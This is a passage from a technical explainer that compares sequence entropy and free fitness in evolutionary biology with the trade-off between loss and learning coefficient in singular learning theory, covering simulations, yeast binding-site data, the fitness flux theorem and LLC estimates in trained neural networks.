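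A lineage with many equivalent states does not necessarily adapt easily, either. *The Red Queen's Race in Weight Space*, an online forum post, equates solution volume with mutational robustness, a trait's ability to survive random mutations unchanged. It distinguishes this from evolvability, which it describes as being only a few changes away from a good solution to a new problem. A large neutral network may help a population reach such a solution, but its size alone does not determine which other phenotypes are nearby.

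## Simulated populations: does the commoner phenotype win as predicted?

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the fitness function and can often count the genotypes, so the population's behavior can be compared with the prediction from free fitness. Many simulations assume weak mutation, with one mutation proposed at a time and accepted with its probability of fixation. If mutation alone satisfies detailed balance, such a simulation must eventually approach the stationary distribution, so long-run agreement follows from the mathematics. The simulations are more useful for measuring how much phenotypes differ in sequence entropy under a realistic genotype-phenotype map, and for checking whether populations reach the stationary distribution in a reasonable time.

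### Patterning an embryo

In *Statistical Mechanics of Evolution and the Map from Sequence to Function*, Khatri summarizes simulations from a 2009 paper with Tom McLeish and Richard Sear. In these simulations, a gene has to respond like a switch to a morphogen, a substance whose concentration falls gradually along an embryo. Fitness depends on how well the gene does this. The model calculates the response from the molecules that regulate the gene, and the simulations include mutation, selection and drift.

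In small populations, independent runs converged on the same phenotype because many more genotypes produce it than produce the fittest one. In large populations, the runs converged on the fittest phenotype. Free fitness predicts both results. In still larger populations, however, only the traits with the greatest effect on fitness were the same in every run.

Khatri and Goldstein (2019), in *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model*, describe how each of the remaining traits takes a random value and then stops changing because the population is stuck at a local optimum. At equilibrium these traits would keep changing, so the populations have not reached the stationary distribution. Similarly, the atoms in glass stop moving before they reach their lowest-energy arrangement. Khatri concludes that many conserved traits may be frozen accidents that have little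 effect on fitness.

### Hybrids and speciation

Where a population sits between high fitness and high sequence entropy also affects how soon separated populations become different species. Suppose an ancestor has the variants a and b at two genes. After a split, one lineage may evolve Ab and the other aB. A hybrid can then combine A with B, a combination that selection has never acted on. If A and B don't work together, biologists call this a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility.

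Khatri and Goldstein studied such hybrids with their 2015 model of protein–DNA binding, where κ sets how steeply log fitness falls with the number of mismatches, r. They used ten positions and a viability limit of about seven mismatches. If r varies continuously, its most probable value is

r₀ = 1 / (2(κN_e + 1/ℓ))

where ℓ is the number of positions. In very small populations this is ℓ/2, or five mismatches, the value with the most sequences. In very large ones it is close to zero. The hybrids of a small population therefore start out nearer to the limit of viability.

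The table gives values from their formulas. The last column is for the time in which each lineage would accumulate about one neutral substitution.

| 4N_eκ | Most probable number of mismatches | Distance from the limit | Chance that a given hybrid is inviable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 1 in 100 billion |

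A genome may have around 100,000 pairs of interacting genes, so Khatri and Goldstein expect speciation once the chance per pair reaches about 1 in 100,000. At the time shown in the table, the two smallest populations have passed this point and the other two are still far below it.

The formulas agreed well with simulations of up to a million runs per setting. But the simulations used free fitness as an input, so they test the approximations behind the formulas, not free fitness itself. The continuous approximation is also doubtful for large populations, where single mutations change fitness by too much for drift to overcome. Khatri and Goldstein expect this to slow substitutions and so delay speciation in large populations even further.

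Natural populations offer some indirect support. Cichlid fish in Lake Malawi, with effective population sizes of 100 to 10,000, become reproductively isolated within 1 to 10 million years. Domestic chickens, with estimated effective sizes of 100,000 to a million, can still interbreed with guineafowl after about 55 million years of separation. But fish and birds differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

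The 2019 simulations are a better test because they follow sequences and contain no entropy term. They use a modified version of the embryo model, in which the genome has the equivalent of 60 positions. Binary strings represent the contacts between molecules, with ten positions for each protein-DNA contact and five for each protein-protein contact. Selection acts only on the final pattern, which is best when the gene is active only in the front half of the embryo. Organisms below a set fitness are inviable.

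Khatri and Goldstein varied 2N_eκ from 0.1 to 100, where κ is now the contribution of the pattern to fitness. When this product was far above 10, fitness was distributed around its maximum, as conventional theory predicts. When it was 1 or less, the populations were at the edge of viability, because barely adequate patterns have the most genotypes producing them. Incompatibilities again arose sooner in smaller populations. At moderate population sizes, the earliest ones involved the molecular contacts under the weakest selection, which were more likely to have been poor already in the common ancestor.

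The effect therefore appears both under direct selection for strong binding, which automatically makes the fittest sequences rare, and when many combinations of binding strengths can produce a good pattern.

### Protein stability under biased mutation

With mutation alone, the populations in these models would visit all sequences equally often. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* instead simulates a gene in a haploid Moran population with varying mutation bias, toward either the bases G and C or the bases A and T. For each mutant, the program translates the gene into a protein, estimates its stability and calculates the chance of fixation.

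A protein can fail by unfolding or by folding into the wrong shape. A mutation bias toward A and T produces more amino acids that avoid water, which makes a protein less likely to unfold but more likely to misfold. Fitness requires stability against both, so each population size has a best mutation bias. The best share of G and C was low in small populations, high in intermediate ones and about 50% in large ones.

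The theory gives a reason why the best mutation bias depends on population size. In a large population, selection can maintain both kinds of stability, although most mutations reduce them. In a small population, selection is weaker, so the protein's stability depends more on which sequences mutation produces most often. Changing the bias can then make fitter proteins more common before selection acts. Once corrected for mutation bias, sequence entropy may oppose fitness less strongly than a simple count of sequences would suggest.

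The paper connects this to bacteria that live inside the cells of other organisms. Most of these bacteria have small effective populations and a mutation bias toward A and T. In the simulations, small populations with this bias eventually gain a significant advantage over those without it. The correlation in bacteria is consistent with the bias having spread because of this advantage, but does not establish that it did. The result for large populations is also uncertain, because the model requires mutations to be rare, and the paper notes that they are not rare enough in large populations even for a single gene.

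### What happens after a gene duplicates

The embryo simulations show sequence entropy only through its effects. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* (Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues, 2017) calculates it directly for a problem in gene regulation. In the model, a single transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, responds to two external signals and controls two genes. The transcription factor's own gene then duplicates, and selection favors each copy responding to one signal and controlling one gene.

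The binding sites are five bases long, and each mismatch weakens binding by 3k_BT. Mutations can change the binding sites, the sequences the proteins prefer, or the signals the proteins respond to. The steady state follows the weak-mutation formula, with fitness multiplied by 2N. The model describes each genotype only by its mismatches and signal responses, so Friedlander and colleagues could compute the whole distribution, including the entropy term.

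They grouped the genotypes into a few outcomes. In one of them, neither signal reaches the genes. About 10,000 times as many genotypes produce this failure as produce full specialization, the fittest outcome.

A rough calculation shows how strong selection must be to outweigh this 10,000-fold difference in number. In Friedlander and colleagues' standard setting, each signal is present half of the time. With selection of strength s, a network that never activates either gene has fitness −s, and a perfect network has fitness zero. If every genotype in each group had these values, specialization would become more probable when 2Ns exceeded ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, or Ns ≈ 4.6. At Ns = 25, where they compare the free fitness of the outcomes, selection easily outweighs the difference in number.

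The calculation is more complicated in practice because genotypes with the same outcome can differ in fitness. Friedlander and colleagues found that the average or median fitness of an outcome is a poor substitute for the full sum over its genotypes. The result also depends on how often the two signals occur together in the environment. When they usually do, a network that has lost one of the copies can do nearly as well as a specialized one, since a response to the wrong signal is rarely a mistake. At Ns = 25, full specialization had the highest free fitness only when the correlation between the signals was low.

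These are long-run probabilities. Friedlander and colleagues also found that specialization is usually slow, though mutations that make a transcription factor less selective about its binding sites can speed it up greatly.

### The spectral radius of a genotype network

When mutations are frequent, a population contains many genotypes, and many offspring are mutants. A phenotype then has an advantage if its genotypes tend to mutate into one another, because more offspring keep the phenotype. The number of genotypes that produce a phenotype does not fully determine this advantage.

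An RNA or DNA sequence of two bases has six neighbors one mutation away. Suppose phenotype X consists of the sequences AA, AC and AG, and phenotype Y of TC, TT and CT. Each sequence in X can turn into either of the other two with a single mutation. In Y, only TT can, because TC and CT differ at both positions.

If mutations are rare and unbiased, X and Y have the same sequence entropy, so they are equally probable if they are equally fit. But a very large population with phenotype Y gathers around TT, where more of the mutant offspring keep the phenotype. In the long run, 41% of the population has the sequence TT and 29% has each of the other two. An individual then has an average of 1.41 neighboring sequences with its own phenotype, compared with 2 for phenotype X.

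This average is the spectral radius, γ, of the phenotype's genotype network. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with a 1 for every pair of genotypes that a single mutation connects and a 0 for every other pair. γ is never below the plain average number of neighbors, which is 1.33 for Y, because populations collect in the better-connected parts of a network.

Catalán, García-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness*, show how γ enters into competition between two phenotypes. If each individual leaves r copies per generation and each copy has a mutation with probability μ, a phenotype's long-run growth factor is

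λ = r[1 − μ + μγ/((A − 1)L)]

Here λ is a growth factor, unrelated to the learning coefficient. A is the number of letters and L is the sequence length, so each genotype has (A − 1)L neighbors. The first part, 1 − μ, covers copies without a mutation, and the rest covers mutants that keep the phenotype. If few mutations lead from one phenotype to the other, most of the population ends up with the phenotype that has the larger λ.

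In the example, if half of all copies have a mutation, λ is 0.667r for X and 0.618r for Y, so Y must replicate about 7.9% faster than X to win. If only 1% of copies have a mutation, Y needs to replicate only 0.1% faster.

This rule does not include population size. The advantage it describes depends on the mutation rate and remains in an infinite population, unlike the advantage from sequence entropy in the weak-mutation regime. In an extreme form of this effect, called survival of the flattest, a population with a high mutation rate settles on genotypes that replicate more slowly but lose less from mutation.

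Catalán and colleagues tested the rule on all of the roughly 268 million RNA sequences of 14 bases. These sequences form 3,311 networks, each with a single folded pattern, and single mutations connect 206,821 pairs of networks. For each pair, they calculated how a population would eventually divide between the two networks. Most pairs followed the rule, with exceptions where the two growth factors were within about 1% of each other. The change from one phenotype to the other was sharp when few mutations connected the pair and more gradual when many did.

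The spectral radius is hard to calculate for large networks, so they also tried to predict the winner from the number of genotypes alone. This works because larger networks tend to be better connected. For RNA of 16 bases, the average number of neighbors with the same phenotype rises by about 3.9 for each tenfold increase in network size. By their approximate formula, a phenotype with a tenth as many genotypes must replicate about 0.08μ faster to make up for its smaller network, or 0.8% faster if one copy in ten has a mutation.

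When two phenotypes of 14-base RNA replicated equally fast and one had ten times as many genotypes, almost none of the population had the smaller phenotype. In the weak-mutation regime, the same tenfold difference gives odds of only 10 to 1, so the population would have the smaller phenotype about 9% of the time. At high mutation rates, the more common phenotype can therefore win by more than the genotype count predicts. Catalán and colleagues found a similar pattern in toyLIFE, a model with binary genomes of 40 positions whose proteins regulate genes. There, the difference had to be about thirtyfold to produce this effect, and the spectral radius was less closely tied to the average number of neighbors.

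These calculations assume infinite populations, so they leave out drift. They show that connections between genotypes matter when mutation is frequent, but not how this effect combines with drift in a population of a few hundred.

Monte Carlo methods make counting easier because they don't require listing every sequence. The physicist Macoto Kikuchi used one to estimate how many gene regulatory networks there are at each level of fitness. Most had low fitness, and highly fit networks were rare. Kikuchi also divided them into networks with one stable response, two-way switches and one-way switches. Such estimates supply the entropy term for the weak-mutation formula. At high mutation rates, we would also need to know how often a mutation turns one type into another.

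### Reaching equilibrium

Even when the stationary distribution favors a phenotype, a population may never have produced it. Frequent phenotypes tend to appear first, and a small fraction of phenotypes can account for nearly all sequences. Catalán and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the number of sequences per RNA pattern. With their values for its mean and width, 99% of all sequences fold into about 2% of the patterns for sequences of 100 bases, and into about 1 in 25,000 patterns for 200 bases. A population that explores a small part of sequence space will therefore miss most patterns, very probably including the fittest. Catalán and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of fitness usually matters little, because the number of patterns within reach still grows with length.

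A population can also get stuck at a good phenotype. Suppose every route to a better one begins with a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% and occurs once in a billion copies. In a Moran population of 100, this mutation takes about 1.7 billion generations on average to become fixed. In a population of 1,000 it takes about 2.3 trillion, and in a population of 10,000 it takes over 10^50. The formula favors the fittest phenotype most strongly in large populations, but these are the least likely to reach it by this route. In real populations, a second mutation may rescue the first before it disappears, but the weak-mutation regime excludes this.

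The search method can introduce its own biases. *From the possible to the optimal* (2026) describes thousands of gene networks for embryonic patterning found by gradient descent instead of simulated evolution. For some goals, the search found many different solutions that performed almost equally well. Under other conditions it found only a few, perhaps because gradient descent could not easily reach the rest. The paper does not separate the biases of gradient descent from the structure of the solution space, and leaves open whether evolution has the same biases.

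Simulations in the weak-mutation regime assume that mutation is rare and reversible and that the environment is constant, so they cannot show that these conditions hold in real populations. De Vladar and Barton saw a need for methods that can handle populations without detailed balance, or without any statistical equilibrium. Khatri and Goldstein cite estimates that selection is weak on 20% to 30% of mutations in humans, but on fewer than 10% in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which gives a rough guide to where drift matters.

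## Genomes and laboratory populations: what has been measured

Biologists don't know the fitness function of a real genome, unlike that of a simulated one, so they use the weak-mutation formula in reverse. They count how often sequences occur and work out which fitness values would produce those counts.

### Reading fitness from sequence counts

Genotype i has the stationary probability π_i = m_i e^(νF_i)/Z. Dividing by the neutral probability m_i and taking logarithms gives

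ln(π_i/m_i) = νF_i − ln Z

The left side compares how often a sequence occurs under selection with how often it would occur through mutation and drift alone. Bioinformaticians use the same log ratio as a score when they search genomes for functional sequences, so Lässig calls this the score–fitness relation in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics*.

Suppose that without selection, sequence 1 would occupy one in a million loci (places in the genome) and sequence 2 four in a million. At the loci under selection, they occupy 2% and 0.4%, which is 20,000 and 1,000 times as many. νF is therefore higher for sequence 1 by ln 20, or 3.0. If ν is 20 million, the difference in log fitness is only 0.00000015. A laboratory competition between the two genotypes could not detect this difference, but over millions of generations it strongly affects which sequence a population carries. The method gives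 only differences in νF, because Z adds an unknown constant, and the value of ν has to come from other data.

In the weak-mutation regime, a single locus gives only one observation. Transcription factor binding sites can provide many, because one factor typically binds to many short DNA sequences near the genes it regulates. If selection is the same at all these sites, they are like repeated draws from one stationary distribution.

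Lässig describes an analysis of CRP, a transcription factor in *E. coli*. The analysis estimated the distribution under selection from about 50 known binding sites, and the neutral distribution from random sequences with the genome's base frequencies. It grouped sequences by binding energy, assuming that sequences that bind equally well are equally fit. A mixture of 99.94% neutral sequences and 0.06% functional sites closely matched the binding energies across the DNA between genes. The inferred νF was constant for sequences that hardly bind and about 10 higher for the strongest binders. A sequence that barely binds needs about three mutations to become a strong site, and each raises νF by about 3.

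Weaker sites are nevertheless common because of sequence entropy. A ten-base site, for example, has one perfect sequence but 30 sequences with one mismatch, 405 with two and 3,240 with three. If each mismatch lowers νF by 3 and sequences with more than three mismatches do not bind, 26% of the sites that bind should be perfect, 38% should have one mismatch, 26% two and 10% three.

The CRP result has a weakness: the binding energies were estimated from the base frequencies at known sites, so a sequence that resembled the common sites would automatically receive a low energy, which means strong binding. A stricter test needs energies measured independently.

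### Measured binding energies in yeast

Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2014), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, combined DNA-binding energies from laboratory measurements of transcription factors in the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* with a catalog of binding sites in its genome. They fitted fitness functions for the 12 factors with enough distinct sites. They estimated the neutral distribution from the frequencies of single bases and pairs of neighboring bases in the DNA between genes. For all 12 factors, the inferred fitness decreased as binding weakened, with no sign of a penalty for binding too tightly.

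They then tested a formula from the physics of binding. A site with energy E is occupied with probability

p(E) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(E − E₀)))

where E₀ is the energy at which the site is occupied half of the time and β is the inverse temperature. If an organism has fitness 1 when the site is occupied and f₀ when it is not, its average fitness is p + f₀(1 − p). This curve is flat for very strong binders, drops near E₀ and levels off at f₀. The alternative was an exponential curve, in which log fitness falls in proportion to energy and each position in the site therefore evolves independently.

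After a correction for its extra parameters, the binding formula did better for 10 of the 12 factors. The support was strong for seven of them, but for another three the exponential curve had a 10% to 15% chance of being the best of the models compared. Under the binding formula, the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the site. This agrees with a prediction in *Adaptive evolution of transcription factor binding sites* (Berg, Willmann and Lässig, 2004) that selection for binding produces correlations between bases at different positions.

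The fitted parameters agree less well with physics. If fitness depended only on how often a site is occupied, the fitted β would equal the physical value at room temperature, 1.69 per kilocalorie per mole, but most fitted values are much lower.

| Transcription factors | Where most sites lie on the curve | Fitted β | Selection compared with the physical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROX1, MET32, PDR3, CUP9, MCM1 | Weak-binding tail | 0.25–0.40 | Stronger |
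| REB1, MET31, YAP7, BAS1 | Near E₀ | 0.50–1.58 | Weaker |
| RPN4, AFT1 | Near E₀ | 2.0 and 5.0 | Stronger |
| STB5 | Strong-binding plateau | 0.32 | Stronger |

Haldane and colleagues conclude that the sites are under selection pressures other than binding energy. Binding energy thus explains the general shape of the fitness function but not its details. Some of the estimates are imprecise, because several factors have few known sites and a range of β values fits their data almost equally well.

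The size of the fitness effects is also uncertain. When losing a site does little harm, the data determine only the product ν(1 − f₀), which was 18 for REB1. If ν is 20 million, losing one REB1 site lowers fitness by about one part in a million. Yeast cannot live without the REB1 protein, but the protein has many binding sites, so small losses of fitness could add up to a lethal one. For five other factors, the best fit had ν between 1.6 and 4 and f₀ near zero, as if losing a single site were fatal. These values can't be right, because all sites in a species should share roughly the same ν, and estimates of yeast's effective population size are in the millions. The statistical comparison favored such a fit only for RPN4, which yeast can live without.

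Using a single fitness function for each factor also requires selection to be similar at all of that factor's sites. Haldane and colleagues tested this for 25 factors. Sites near essential genes did not bind more tightly than other sites, with RPN4 the only significant exception. They also found no consistent relation between binding energy and a gene's expression level, its rate of evolution or its distance from the site. Some factors had only one site in a group, so these tests could have missed moderate differences.

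Binding energy also leaves out a site's context. *The fitness landscapes of acting binding sites* (2010) points out that a tightly bound site may not affect a gene if it stands alone, while a weakly bound one can when other proteins bind nearby. Shifting the spacing between sites by even one base can change what they do.

### The circularity objection

The method infers fitness by assuming that the population is at equilibrium. Dividing the observed frequencies by the neutral ones always gives fitness values that fit the counts perfectly, whether or not this assumption is true. *Formation of Regulatory Modules by Local Sequence Duplication* (2011) states the assumption explicitly when it applies the same relation to binding sites in *Drosophila*. A formula with three or four parameters could fail to fit, so a good fit is evidence about the shape of the fitness function. It is weaker evidence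 of equilibrium, because a population that is still changing can produce a similar shape.

Haldane and colleagues measured the method's errors in simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with ten-base sites. Before the populations reached equilibrium, the method underestimated the strength of selection and overestimated β. When mutations were too frequent for the weak-mutation regime, it overestimated the fitness of weak sites.

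An independent check on the equilibrium assumption is whether yeast has had enough time to reach equilibrium. In the 2013 preprint of their paper, Haldane and colleagues estimate that yeast needs about five billion generations, or roughly two million years, to approach it. *S. cerevisiae* separated from its closest relative 5 to 10 million years ago, so equilibrium is plausible if selection stayed constant. The weak-mutation condition is less secure, because it requires an effective population size well below 27 million and the estimate for yeast is about 10 million. However, only about 1% of ten-base sites vary within the population, which supports the condition.

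Comparing species provides a better test, because fitness inferred from one genome predicts how sites should change. Lässig reports a comparison of 32 CRP sites in *E. coli* with the matching sites in *Salmonella*. The researchers inferred fitness from *E. coli*, used neutral DNA to estimate the time since the species separated, and simulated evolution over that time. Binding energies had changed much less than expected under neutral evolution, and about as much as expected under the inferred fitness function. The prediction could have failed, so this result supports the method.

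Lässig also notes that the pairs of energies are distributed symmetrically between the two species, as detailed balance requires. This is weak evidence for detailed balance, because two lineages that evolved from a common ancestor for the same time and under the same rules would show this symmetry even without it.

Mustonen, Kinney and colleagues (2008), in *Energy-dependent fitness*, made a similar comparison of four yeast species. They found many compensatory mutations, in which one change in a site offsets another, so binding energy changed less than the sequence did, as selection on energy predicts. The differences in energy between species were also consistent with drift under a single fitness function for each factor. But Haldane and colleagues caution that selection may instead favor a particular binding strength at each site, and that these preferred strengths may change over time.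 The variety of sites would then reflect changing selection rather than sequence entropy.

To separate these explanations more directly, a researcher could put different binding sites into living cells, measure fitness from the cells' growth and compare the results with the values inferred from genomes. But a site's effect may be too small to measure and still matter a great deal over evolutionary time. Experiments can more easily test the prediction that fitness at equilibrium rises with population size, as in the virus populations that Tenaillon and colleagues used to estimate drift load.

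The formula can fail for longer sequences if recombination cannot separate their positions. Protein stability and complex gene control often depend on tens to hundreds of such positions. For these traits, Nourmohammad and colleagues propose comparing the differences between populations with the variation within them. Selection for a single best value reduces the differences between populations more than the variation within them, and the ratio of the two depends only weakly on the number of positions. This test requires trait measurements but no sequence data.

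### The fitness flux theorem

Many populations are not at equilibrium because their environment changes. *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution* (Mustonen and Lässig, 2010) measures adaptation in such populations with the fitness flux, which is the selection coefficient of a genotype multiplied by the rate at which its frequency changes. Adding up the flux over a population's history gives the cumulative flux, C. A substitution with selection coefficient s adds s to C, and s is negative if the mutation is harmful.

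In a constant environment, C is the difference in log fitness between the final and initial states, but this does not hold when selection changes. If genotype B is 1% fitter than A in wet periods and A is 1% fitter than B in dry ones, a population that adapts twice, switching from A to B when it turns wet and back when it turns dry, accumulates a flux of about 0.02 even though it ends with the genotype it started with.

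The theorem also uses H, the logarithm of a state's current probability divided by its neutral probability. If ΔH is the change in H between the start and end of a history, then

⟨e^(−νC + ΔH)⟩ = 1

where the brackets denote an average over all possible histories. Selection may vary in any way over time, but mutation and drift alone must satisfy detailed balance.

The proof compares each history with its reverse, in which the changes in selection also run backward. In the weak-mutation regime, a substitution from i to j with selection coefficient s is (m_j/m_i)e^(νs) times as likely as the reverse substitution. Multiplying these ratios along a history, and including the probabilities of its first and last states, shows that the reversed history has e^(−νC + ΔH) times the probability of the original. Since the probabilities of all reversed histories sum to one, the average of this factor is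 one.

An average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average. It follows that

ν⟨C⟩ ≥ ⟨ΔH⟩

Individual populations can violate this bound, but rarely by much. The chance that νC falls below ΔH by 5 or more is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

In a constant environment, the inequality reduces to Iwasa's theorem that free fitness increases. In the earlier example of phenotypes A and B at ν = 200, a population that starts with one genotype of A has an average νC of −2.0, while ⟨H⟩ falls by 13.8. The flux is negative, but it exceeds the lower bound of −13.8 by 11.8, which is ν times the increase in free fitness.

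If the environment keeps changing but the probabilities of the population's states are constant, ⟨ΔH⟩ is zero and the average flux cannot be negative. When detailed balance fails, the flux is positive, so beneficial changes outweigh harmful ones even though average fitness stays the same.

### Tests in bacteria, phages and flies

Mustonen and Lässig illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated populations, each with 12 independent loci. The experiments they cite test consequences of the theorem but not the full equality, since testing that would require averaging an exponential over very many histories.

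One experiment concerns five amino acid changes that help bacteria resist an antibiotic. These changes form 32 genotypes and could occur in 120 orders. In a constant environment, all 120 orders have the same total flux because they start and end with the same genotypes. They differ in whether fitness rises at every step. Strong selection makes harmful substitutions very unlikely, so only the orders in which every step is beneficial should be accessible, which matches the experimental result. In a long-term experiment with *E. coli* under constant conditions, fitness rose while the flux declined, as expected of populations approaching equilibrium.

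A 1999 experiment by Burch and Chao with the bacteriophage φ6 tests equilibrium more directly, without inferring fitness from sequences. The virus populations settled at constant levels of fitness that did not depend on their earlier history and were higher in larger populations. Both results agree with the stationary distribution.

The population size in the experiment also fell and then recovered. The theorem predicts a positive total flux over such a cycle if each change in log fitness is weighted by the population size at the time. For example, if ν falls abruptly from 1,000 to 500 and the population then loses 0.01 in log fitness, the scaled flux is −5. Regaining the same fitness after ν returns to 1,000 contributes +10, for a total of +5. Mustonen and Lässig confirmed the positive total in simulations.

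The fruit fly *Drosophila* is clearly out of equilibrium. Mustonen and Lässig report a scaled flux of about 10 per substitution, based on estimates of how often mutations became fixed and how strongly selection favored them. The average would be zero at equilibrium. The positive value is consistent with the theorem but tests it only weakly, because the theorem rules out just a sustained negative average. It is stronger evidence against applying the equilibrium formula to the whole fly genome. Lässig adds that the direction of selection at individual loci in *Drosophila* changes nearly as often as neutral substitutions occur, and faster in noncoding DNA. Binding sites usually lie in such DNA, so fitness values inferred from their frequencies are less reliable in flies than in *E. coli*, where the comparison with *Salmonella* supports the method.

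## Trained networks: does gradient descent follow the Bayesian trade-off?

Watanabe's formula describes the posterior, but a real network has only one parameter setting at a time. It is usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, so every step includes some noise. Each training run follows one path from one random starting point. Runs may end in each region about as often as the posterior predicts, but Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, not a theorem.

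According to Lee and colleagues, researchers work around this gap by modeling training as an idealized Bayesian process, using singular learning theory to make predictions, and testing those predictions on networks trained by SGD. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) treat the neighborhood of each point on the training path as its own Bayesian model. Sampling within such a neighborhood can measure how much volume surrounds a network, but it is a separate and harder problem to determine whether that volume made training more likely to end there.

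### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a trained solution w* by sampling parameter settings near it, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where β = 1/log n. The first term favors settings with low loss. The second pulls the samples toward w* and takes the place of the small ball in the definition of the LLC. The estimate is

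λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The LLC estimate is the mean deficit multiplied by the strength, nβ, as in the calculation for continuous traits. With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086, so if the samples have an average loss 0.01 above that of w*, the estimated LLC is 10.9. At this value of β, the average of nL_n over the samples also matches the free energy to leading order, which avoids computing the free energy integral.

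Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise and the pull toward w* to ordinary SGD steps. They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Where the exact coefficient is unknown, the estimates are informative only for comparing similar networks.

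The pull toward w* can bias the estimate. In a direction where the excess loss is hw²/2, the true contribution to the LLC is 1/2. The estimator instead gives

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 1 contributes almost exactly 0.5, but one with h = 0.001 contributes only 0.26. The estimator therefore undercounts directions in which the loss rises very slowly.

This may explain a result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. For polynomials fitted to 500 data points, the estimated LLC was lower than half the number of coefficients, the value for a regular model. The pull, perhaps together with short sampling runs, is a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, which is that the limited range of inputs lets different coefficients produce the same function. Two different polynomials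 cannot agree on a whole interval, but for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x^10 by 1 changes the output by less than 0.001, so the loss barely constrains that coefficient. In a second test, on products of two matrices, the estimates had the predicted quadratic shape, but the fitted coefficients were about 13% too low.

The true coefficient also depends on the size of the neighborhood. Enlarging the neighborhood can lower the coefficient by taking in a more degenerate solution nearby, but can never raise it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out.

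The sampler is another source of error, since no theorem guarantees that it converges when the loss surface is this irregular. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on models with known volume scaling and up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each parameter performed best. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that SGLD estimates need many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a direct estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples.

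### Jumps in a toy autoencoder

Chen and colleagues found that the posterior of a small autoencoder switches from a pentagon to a hexagon at 600 to 700 examples. They also trained this network by SGD. One set of runs used 1,000 examples and started near a square solution. Another set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss typically stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and the levels matched those of known polygon solutions. The estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped.

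From this they proposed that for every jump in training, there is a sample size at which the posterior makes the same jump (the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis). A jump that lowers the loss can have such a counterpart only if it also raises the LLC. Otherwise the new solution has lower loss and no higher LLC, so it has the higher posterior probability at every sample size, apart from the effect of constant terms. All the jumps they list raised the estimated LLC. Their analysis suggests that most have a Bayesian counterpart, but it was inconclusive for two jumps between variants of the square.

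Training does not always make a switch that the posterior makes. Chen and colleagues never saw training jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the first set of runs used more examples than the posterior needs to make this switch. They suggest that the jump may be possible but very improbable at any one step. Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to a variant of it with one positive bias. This variant has the same LLC as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss (0.062 compared with 0.048), so, apart from constant terms, the posterior never prefers it to the hexagon. These runs resemble the simulated populations that got stuck at a local optimum when a better one was available.

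In the first set of runs, the number of examples, n, was fixed at 1,000 throughout training, so an increase in n cannot have caused the jumps. Training and the posterior pass through some of the same solutions in the same order, but the order in training needs an explanation other than growing n.

### Stages in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar changes in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For one of these, a language model with about 3 million parameters, they estimated the LLC throughout training. They then divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly leveled off.

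Most of the stages coincided with changes in what the model could do. It first learned which word fragments tend to follow which others, then common longer sequences. Later it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word fragment and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Runs from other random starting points had similar stages. In a second network, trained on a regression task, measures of curvature did not show the clear boundaries between stages that the LLC did.

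Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development. The LLC is useful here for detecting change. The results are weaker evidence for the Bayesian trade-off, because the LLC fell in some stages and rose in others. If both the loss and the LLC fall, the later solution is better in both respects, and the formula does not explain why the network did not find it sooner.

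*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of competition between two solutions. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. The input is a list of eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights are the same throughout a sequence, so the network can infer them from earlier pairs and use them to predict the next output. The training data contain M different sets of weights, where M ranges from 1 to 32,768, with one further case where it is unlimited.

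A network can do well at this task by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any set of weights, or by memorizing the M sets of weights and working out which one applies. Memorization is more accurate on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters. At intermediate values of M, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved toward memorization, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose.

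Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off that shifts during training. Ridge regression is favored at first because it is simpler, while memorization is more complex but has a lower loss. Their LLC estimates supported this explanation. The explanation also fits the effect of M. With more sets of weights, ridge regression comes closer to the best possible predictions, so δL shrinks. A smaller δL delays the switch, according to the formula for the critical sample size.

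Learning speed and solution volume would both produce this order of the two solutions, so the order does not prove that volume is the cause. For a related classification task, Carroll and colleagues cite a simplified model by Nguyen and Reddy in which networks acquire the general method first because they learn it faster.

### Grokking

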